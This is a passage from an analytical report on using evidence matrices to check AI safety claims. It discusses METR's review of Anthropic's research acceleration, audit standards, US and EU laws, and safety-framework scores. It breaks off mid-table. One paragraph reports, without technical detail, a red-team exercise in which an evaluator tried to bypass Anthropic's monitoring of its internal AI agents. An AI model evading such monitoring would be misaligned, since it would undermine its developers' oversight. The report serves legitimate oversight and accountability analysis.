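The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025 the scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A system card for one of Anthropic's smaller models had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included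 newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A matrix should therefore have separate rows for "progress has sped up" and "progress has doubled". The first claim has fairly good support because all of these estimates are above 1, though the lowest is only 1.1. The second remains open because 2 is well inside the interval.

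METR judged overall, using the private evidence as well, that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at around double the pace of the earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and its team did not fully agree. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

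METR's figure is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI made its research less than twice as fast, because METR compares the current pace of research with an earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The true multiplier is probably somewhat higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

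Staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls on the company's chat system, reporting on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### What METR could and could not discuss

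METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It could also publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR added a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The version below follows the same logic but groups the evidence by claim:

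| Claim | What METR saw | What the public can see | What readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before. | Scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks, and internal measures of training progress | The AECI trend, its interval and the results of other methods | Key intermediate measures, and how well they agree with the AECI |
| AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. | Surveys, code counts, spending on agents, and data on algorithmic progress | Poll averages, some remarks from interviews and the estimate of 80% | The estimates of algorithmic progress |
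| Nothing METR saw is likely to stop progress within 12 months. | Internal data and analysis of possible bottlenecks | The conclusion, and METR's admission that it is not confident in it | The details of each bottleneck |
| Future models will continue the trend. | Anthropic's forecasts for a future model | The fact that METR saw forecasts | The forecasts |

An outsider can dispute the first row by redrawing the trend or objecting to the index, but can do almost nothing with the third, which may matter most for deciding how urgent the danger is. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, which suggests that another reviewer with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

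Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, gave a longer defence, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about.

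Anthropic's argument for the redactions is better than the usual appeal to trade secrecy. A company that publishes its servers' password rules harms mainly itself, whereas publishing a method for faster AI research could make the whole industry harder to control. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any evidence on this subject, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell whether a particular passage described such a method or was merely embarrassing. In 2025, METR examined the redactions and called them reasonable. This time it reported Anthropic's reason and described how the redactions affected its findings.

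METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would for a simple pass-or-fail result, which a trusted reviewer could report with little loss to readers. Here, they prevent readers from finding an interpretation the reviewers may have missed.

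The company could reduce the loss without publishing a recipe. It could show the full report to a second group of reviewers who have not seen the first group's conclusions, and publish how far the two groups agree. It could also release the redacted passages after a year or two, when competitors would have less use for them. Thezvi would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full report.

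### Longer access and embedded evaluators

The conclusions a reviewer can draw depend on how long she stays and how much she can verify herself. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make this explicit. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Higher levels require more access and less reliance on the company's word, so they justify stronger conclusions. An auditor at the lowest level can conclude that a claim is well supported only by assuming that the records she received are honest and complete, an assumption she needs until near the top of the scale.

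METR had unusually deep access for its work at Anthropic, but it had limited time and studied records that the company supplied. Its conclusions are subject to both limits, which an evidence matrix should state in the warrant.

Even when everyone is honest, a review can be out of date by the time it is published. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. The verdict may have been right about the July models, but it could not establish whether the newest ones were past the threshold.

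Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, could shorten this delay. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and the company committed to embedded outside evaluators as part of that effort. McCandlish has stressed that METR's assessment began well before this commitment and is separate from it. The terms Anthropic announced in October cover the evaluators' access and the categories of information the company may redact. They give the company no veto over publication.

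The lack of a veto protects the verdict better than it protects the evidence. METR was already free to publish its main conclusions in November, but readers still could not check most of the evidence behind them. The redaction categories therefore need the closest scrutiny. A category such as "the layout of the security system" is narrow enough for an evaluator to object when the company stretches it, but "commercially sensitive information" could cover nearly everything in the table above. It also matters who decides whether a passage falls into a category, and whether the evaluator may tell the public that she disagreed.

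Access can also include permission to attack a system. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to bypass part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI with the research group Redwood Research, which METR reported in October. Such tests give stronger evidence about a safeguard than a checklist does, because the reviewer does not depend on the company's description of it. The evidence for the fixes is weaker, because according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. The matrix would need separate rows for the test and the fix.

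### How independent the reviewers are

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but it accepts access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. Donations fund its work, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not depend financially on any company's goodwill. But it cannot review private evidence without access, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

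Criticism does not seem to have ended METR's relationship with Anthropic so far. In May 2026, METR rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report, and three months later it began the assessment with the deepest access it had described. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence comes from a single company, and nobody can see what a reviewer chose to leave out.

A reviewer's dependence on the company also affects which questions get answered. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company that can withdraw a question after seeing where the work is heading has some control over the result, even if it never edits the report. As with a test, both sides should fix the questions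 in advance, and the reviewer should publish any that the company later withdraws, as METR did here. An evidence matrix should keep the row for a withdrawn question and leave its evidence cells empty.

Staffing is a subtler weakness, because few people understand the training of the most advanced models and the companies would like to hire them. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. This deals with the known case but does less about reviewers who hope for a future offer. METR also worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and commented on drafts. They were probably the best people to explain the numbers, so METR would have found it hard to notice if they had misunderstood something.

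Readers who want to correct for Anthropic's interests would not know whether to adjust METR's finding on acceleration up or down. Anthropic may have wanted METR to find as little acceleration as possible. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

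Companies have reason to be careful about access, because every additional reviewer is another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believed that they had reached nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a fair reason to have reviewers work in a secure room on the company's premises, but a poor reason to keep them out.

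Anthropic could also have published its own estimate without letting anyone check it. Outsiders would then not have known that the private August report was less certain than the public one, or that the newest models had raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic chose to allow the review, and it also chose the limits. The matrix can show those limits if the cell for what the reviewer saw also records what she asked for and did not get.

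## Matrices in certification, standards and law

METR reviewed Anthropic at the company's invitation and partly on its terms. Certifiers and lawmakers instead decide in advance who reviews a company and what the reviewers examine. Certifiers already use a table that resembles an evidence matrix.

### The statement of applicability

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, a company must write a statement of applicability. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as logging what a system does, assessing its effects on people and telling users about incidents. The company decides which controls its risks call for and gives a reason for including or leaving out each one. The statement only has to cover the controls and the reasons, but companies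 usually add columns for progress and evidence because the auditor will ask about both.

If the pharmacy chain wanted a certificate that covered its chatbot, one row might look like this:

| Control | Does it apply? | Reason | Evidence of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation of the AI system | Yes | The risk assessment lists wrong doses. | A test procedure approved on 10 January, and test reports for the last four releases |

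An auditor would read the procedure, pick two of the four releases, and check that each was tested before release and that someone with authority approved the test result. If so, the auditor would accept the row.

But the pharmacy itself set the pass mark in that procedure. Suppose a release passes if at most 5% of its answers are unsafe, and all four releases scored about 3%. At 50,000 questions a month, a chatbot that passed every test would still give about 1,500 unsafe answers a month. The auditor may well ask why 5% is acceptable, since the standard also requires the pharmacy to assess its risks and evaluate how well its system works. However, the pharmacy sets its own risk criteria, and the certificate covers the management system rather than the chatbot.

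A control can also work exactly as written and prevent very little harm. Suppose pharmacists have to review every answer that a filter flags, and one month's log shows 1,000 flagged answers and 1,000 reviews. If the chatbot gave 150 unsafe answers that month and the filter flagged only 15 of them, the pharmacists never saw the other 135, and those answers are not in the log. To find any of them, somebody would have to grade a random sample of the 49,000 answers that the filter let through, and a sample of 1,000 would contain only about three.

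In an evidence matrix, "pharmacists review every flagged answer" and "the filter flags unsafe answers" would be separate claims. The log of pharmacists' reviews is good evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second.

### What an assessor does with an unmet item

When an auditor finds that a company does not meet a requirement, she records a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One missing test report out of four would probably be minor. If the pharmacy had tested none of its releases, the nonconformity would be major.

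The company must then make a correction, such as running the missing test, and take corrective action to address the cause, such as changing the release software so that nobody can publish a version without a test report. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can accept a plan for the repair. For a major one, it has to verify the repair before it grants the certificate, and if it cannot do so within six months of the main audit, it has to repeat that audit. A company that already has a certificate can lose it if it doesn't make the repair, since auditors come back at least once a year.

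This procedure sets a deadline and a consequence, which matrices often lack. It works less well when the evidence is inconclusive. A missing test report is easy to recognise as a nonconformity, but a test may meet every written requirement even if it hardly resembles customers' real questions.

### Standards that require an argument

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. The manufacturer has to write a safety case, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard lists many topics that the case has to address, such as unusual road users or failed sensors. The manufacturer can depart from many of these items, but often has to give a written reason. UL 4600 is therefore partly a checklist for testing whether the safety case has left something out.

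Suppose the pharmacy chain buys robots that deliver prescriptions along pavements. For ISO/IEC 42001, the chain could show a procedure for testing how the robots behave near pedestrians. For UL 4600, the manufacturer would have to argue that the robots are acceptably safe near pedestrians, and the procedure would be one piece of support. The manufacturer would also have to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that a robot passes within half a metre of a pedestrian at most once in 1,000 kilometres, and street records show five such passes over that distance, the claim is in doubt even if nobody was hurt. The manufacturer then has to fix the robot or revise the argument.

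ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is more general: it applies to any system and to properties other than safety, such as security. It defines the vocabulary of assurance cases, and its second part specifies the minimum structure and contents of a case. A company could use it to structure an assurance case for Larch 2.

| Standard | What the assessor examines | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a management system and follows it | Which risks are acceptable, and how good each control has to be |
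| UL 4600 | Whether the safety case for a product is complete and well supported | The design, the test methods and the acceptable level of risk |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, part 2 | Whether an assurance case has the required parts | The property claimed and the strength of the evidence |

None of the three sets a failure rate for a chatbot or a robot. UL 4600 comes closest to judging a product's safety, because its assessor can reject evidence that does not support its claim. The assessor can then refuse to confirm that the product conforms until the manufacturer closes the gap.

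### What EU law requires companies to document

Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU's AI Act require the provider of a high-risk system, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to prepare technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. The documentation describes the system's purpose, design, data, limits and risks, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Two of the Act's requirements match columns of an evidence matrix. The provider has to test against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, which are acceptance criteria. It also has to explain why its performance metrics suit the system, which is a warrant for proxy validity.

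The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. It moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter requires a Model Report. In the report, the developer must explain why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate this justification. Google DeepMind's scheming case, with its informal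 limit of four months, would probably have needed more precise conditions. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that readers can see what the model did.

The table below maps three of these duties. The first two rows are about invented software that ranks job applicants for the pharmacy chain, and the third is about Larch 2:

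| Duty | Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a high-risk system against thresholds set beforehand (Article 9) | The software ranks equally qualified applicants alike, whether or not they took a career break. | A signed report on 5,000 past applications in Germany | The chain also hires in Spain. |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Recruiters notice and correct bad rankings. | A button for overruling the software, and a training manual | Nobody has measured whether recruiters overrule it when it is wrong. |
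| Justify the decision to release a model (Code of Practice) | The risk that Larch 2 helps someone make a nerve agent is acceptable. | No usable instructions in 150 hours of attacks in English | 150 hours of attacks in Mandarin, and the conditions that would void the result |

The oversight row has the same weakness as the pharmacy's statement of applicability, since the button exists but may not change any decision, and an outsider might not find out. Providers of recruitment software assess their own conformity, and the authorities see the documentation when they ask for it. Model Reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

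### An audit every year in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

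The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model's weights and risks from using models internally. The Act covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to the pharmacy's wrong doses. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few kinds of incident.

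The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied and explains any material deviation. She also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the managers in charge of safety have real authority. She gets unredacted access to everything reasonably necessary, though the company may require her to read it on its premises without taking notes. The company may pay her, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

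Suppose the framework for Larch 2 makes the promise in row M4 that staff review 99% of flagged accounts within 24 hours. The auditor can draw 299 accounts at random from the log, and if none was reviewed late, she has good evidence that the company keeps the promise. If the framework instead promised a review within 30 days, she could still find full compliance, because the Act sets no time limit. A yearly audit of this kind is probably closer to the bottom of the AI Assurance Levels than to the work of an embedded evaluator.

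The auditor arguably has to check the company's public statements against the evidence, as well as its procedures. The audit covers the whole section of the Act, and that section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. If the company advertised that Larch 2's filters stop nerve agent recipes in every language, she could point out that the filters hadn't been tested in Mandarin. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

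Only the state's Attorney General can sue. A first violation costs up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The publicity would probably hurt the largest companies more than the fine. Companies have to publish the audit report within 30 days and describe the nature of any redactions and the reason for them. The Act gives officials access to the report "with redactions", but another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so it is unclear which version they get to see.

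### California's rules for auditors

California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither creates a general duty to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework it sets up as voluntary. By 2028, a state agency has to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency considers these when it decides on an application, but the law sets no minimum standard for the quality of a benchmark.

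CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill in which judges would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft would have created a commission to write audit standards. A California State Assembly analysis describes two sets, one for minimum compliance with the law and another for systems that substantially exceed it. Lawmakers dropped both ideas. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive.

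Dropping the presumption was probably wise while nobody had agreed on what a good audit contains, since a lenient verifier could have protected a dangerous product. But it also removed the best reason for a company to volunteer.

AB 1405, the companion law, governs auditors who check whether a company's controls comply with state law. From 2029 they must register with the state. Their reports must describe anything within the scope that they did not assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to them (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). This requirement is in effect the last column of an evidence matrix. METR voluntarily disclosed such limits in its table of what it could and could not discuss at Anthropic.

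Under the law, the auditor must give the report to the company but doesn't have to publish it. Licensed accountants can comply more easily, because the law treats their report as complete if it addresses the same subjects and they follow their profession's standards. The final law also has weaker independence rules than an early version, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. It bars individuals from seeking or negotiating a job only while they work on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer the following month could still be tempted to be lenient.

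### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that refused its auditor a document would break a promise, but the auditor could not enforce the accord in court. The auditor's main leverage is therefore the threat to disclose the refusal publicly or resign.

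The four sets of rules leave different things open:

| Rules | Must the company have an audit? | What the auditor must check | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 if it is large enough | Compliance with the Act and the company's framework, and its internal controls | "Substantially complied", "material", and which auditing standards apply to AI |
| California AB 1405 | No, but whoever audits compliance with state law must register from 2029 | Matters within the agreed scope, including whether the company follows its own safety rules | The scope, and the standards where the industry has none |
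| California SB 813 | No | Nothing specific, though designated organisations must be able to assess risks | The tests, the metrics and any passing mark |
| White House accord | Only by its own promise | Internal controls | What a company owes anyone if it breaks the promise |

Illinois law requires auditing and publication, and California law requires a list of gaps in the evidence. A law that combined these requirements would produce something close to a public evidence matrix. The auditor would still need claims worth checking, though, and in Illinois the company writes most of the claims itself in its framework.

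### What the companies' frameworks promise

It therefore matters how much companies promise in these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35% in the first version of the study, and from 8% to 34% in a revised version, with a median of 18%. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

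The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four groups. Risk identification covers finding dangers, including unknown ones. Analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it would measure that risk. Treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks. One criterion is whether the framework clearly states the most risk the company will accept in each area, even if only by describing a scenario.

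Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0, and one that addresses it moderately but leaves important gaps gets 50. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. Criteria have different weights within a group, but the four groups count equally, so Anthropic's total is

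(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34%

| Framework | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

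The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. It would still reach only 39% on analysis and evaluation, partly because no company gives a number for the most risk it will impose on society. Without such a number, a company can hardly show that its safeguards are strong enough, and an auditor has no fixed limit to check them against.

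Companies next to each other in the ranking have similar scores. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising a company's score on one criterion from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its total, so three such changes could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

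Stelling and colleagues' scores measure written commitments. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework describes threats and later monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The two results are compatible because a company can do careful work that it has not committed to in its framework. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues give no credit for such work unless the current framework includes it, because the company may have stopped doing it.

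Companies can also break their commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for hacking ability that xAI had included in its draft framework but left out of the final version. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights.

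A high score also doesn't mean that the promised process is good. A company gets credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, and for promising an outside audit even if it picks an incompetent auditor. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work. In an evidence matrix, their study would help fill the columns for claims and acceptance criteria, but not the column for "current evidence".

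Their low marks for vague language matter more now that states enforce frameworks. California's existing law on frontier models fines a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and Illinois will do the same. A framework that says "we may pause, as appropriate" would be much harder to violate than one that says "we will pause". Several leading companies had already moved towards the vaguer wording in their latest frameworks, and the fines give them another reason to do so. Public scoring is one of the few pressures against it.

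### When a safety statement ends up in court

General consumer law also applies to the safety claims companies make to customers, even where no AI law does. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. They are seeking fines and court orders against misleading safety claims. No court has ruled on the allegations.

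The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists the harms the states allege, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement to commit suicide or violence. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, the states also allege that OpenAI misled users into believing it had tested ChatGPT adequately. The allegations about harm and about testing need different evidence, because either could be true without the other.

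A company can break consumer law by implying to customers that it has evidence it lacks, but a missing test does not by itself break the law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising nationally, set out the usual rule in 1984. A company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before it makes the claim, and if it says that tests prove something, it needs those tests. State laws differ, but many follow similar principles. "We take safety seriously" is usually too vague to be deceptive, and that vagueness also makes it a poor row in a matrix. A claim such as "Safe for children under 13" is specific enough to be false, and Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* relays a report that the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe for that age group.

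A court assessing such a claim would want to know what OpenAI said and when, what an ordinary parent would have understood, and what evidence the company had at the time. OpenAI has pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and some of the allegations may concern earlier events. The newer version could support what OpenAI says now, but it is not evidence for statements made before it existed. Releasing it was also not an admission that the older version was unsafe, since companies also improve products that were good enough.

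Some of the demands go beyond advertising. Free Press Journal writes that the states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that those models are aligned with human values. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes a similar demand to Arkansas alone, and describes it as a restriction until additional safeguards are in place. These versions differ greatly, because OpenAI could install and test a safeguard, but nobody knows how to show with behavioural tests alone that a model has no hidden aims. A court that ordered the stricter version would have to decide what evidence would be enough, and without an acceptance criterion the order could amount to a permanent ban.

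An evidence matrix could become evidence in a case like this. If the pharmacy's matrix recorded on 2 March that nobody had tested the chatbot in Spanish, and the pharmacy advertised safe advice in Spanish on 3 March, a prosecutor would need little else to show that the pharmacy knew about the gap. Its lawyers might therefore prefer not to have a matrix. But without dated records of its tests, the pharmacy would find it hard to prove that it had a reasonable basis for the claims that were true.

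## How matrices mislead and how they are kept up to date

Filling in an evidence matrix takes time that engineers could spend looking for faults, so a company may reasonably ask whether the matrix makes its product any safer. Nobody appears to have tested this. There is some research on safety cases, but it doesn't settle whether they make products safer either.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

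NASA commissioned the main work on this question. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of industries and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. A second report by the same team, published two years later, drew on earlier literature and interviews. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) lists seven claims from the second report, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient path to certification. These claims come from a literature with very little systematic data and from practitioners' own accounts, which may be biased in favour of safety cases they have spent a long time working on.

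Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". They work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation originated, so they have no obvious reason to be harsh. They note that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, and don't conclude that safety cases are useless. They think the useful question is whether a safety case does more good than spending the same money another way, such as on following a standard that specifies exactly what engineers must do.

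Accident counts could in principle show whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose one system in 100 has a serious accident each year, and safety cases halve that rate. A study would need about 68 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That means following roughly 900 systems with safety cases and 900 without for five years. Companies would also have to let researchers decide at random who writes a safety case.

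Habli and colleagues outline a more modest study of aircraft software, which would compare a safety case with a hazard log and with the documents that aviation's software standard requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better, and then count software-related safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would hardly matter for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, but would reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, safety cases would help most with unfamiliar systems, which would be encouraging for AI. But this is only a hypothesis, and the study would be expensive.

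Experiments on how people write and read arguments cost less. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument, and cites earlier research which found that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* describes an experiment in a neighbouring field, intelligence and information analysis. Participants evaluated and explained the arguments in two articles, and the researchers assessed whether the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's format, which separates a claim from its grounds and warrant, helped them. No earlier controlled research had shown that it did. Language models can also review assurance cases, but *LLMs as Judges* (2025) concludes that people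 still need to refine the results. Experiments like these may show which format helps a reader notice a bad argument, but not whether anyone then fixes the system.

### How the Nimrod safety case missed a fire

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe.

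The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The inquiry's report, also titled *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

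Thirty years without such a fire is weaker evidence than it seems. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no other knowledge, there would still be a one in four chance of a fire in the next ten years.

According to *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard around the hot pipe. The ministry's team then wrongly rated that hazard as tolerable. In an evidence matrix, its row might have looked like this (the wording is invented):

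| Column | Likely entry | Would it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Leaking fuel cannot reach a pipe hot enough to ignite it. | Yes, if someone had compared the claim with the aircraft |
| Current evidence | 30 years of flying | Yes, because the entry contains no analysis of this hazard |
| Who produced it | BAE Systems and the ministry, with an independent adviser | No, because the entry looks reassuring |
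| Missing evidence | An analysis of leaks near the pipe | Yes, until someone deleted the entry |
| Degree of support | "Open", later "tolerable" | Only before the change |
| Expiry trigger | Any fuel leak or damaged hot pipe on a Nimrod | Probably |

The last row includes the word "probably" because Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* mentions several earlier incidents that should have been a "wake up call". No column would have recorded that the team already believed the aircraft was safe when they started work. A reader could have suspected this only from the row's history, in which the hazard went from "open" to "tolerable" without a proper analysis. A matrix should therefore keep its old entries, each with a date and the name of whoever changed it.

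Haddon-Cave blamed the people who wrote the safety case more than he blamed the method. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his argument that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He made this judgement in hindsight, knowing where the fire had started, but it is easier to believe because the hazard was already on the list.

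### Signs of a misleading matrix

An AI company can produce the same kind of paperwork as a table. Most of the ways this happens leave signs that a reader can look for:

| What goes wrong | Sign | Countermeasure | Cost |
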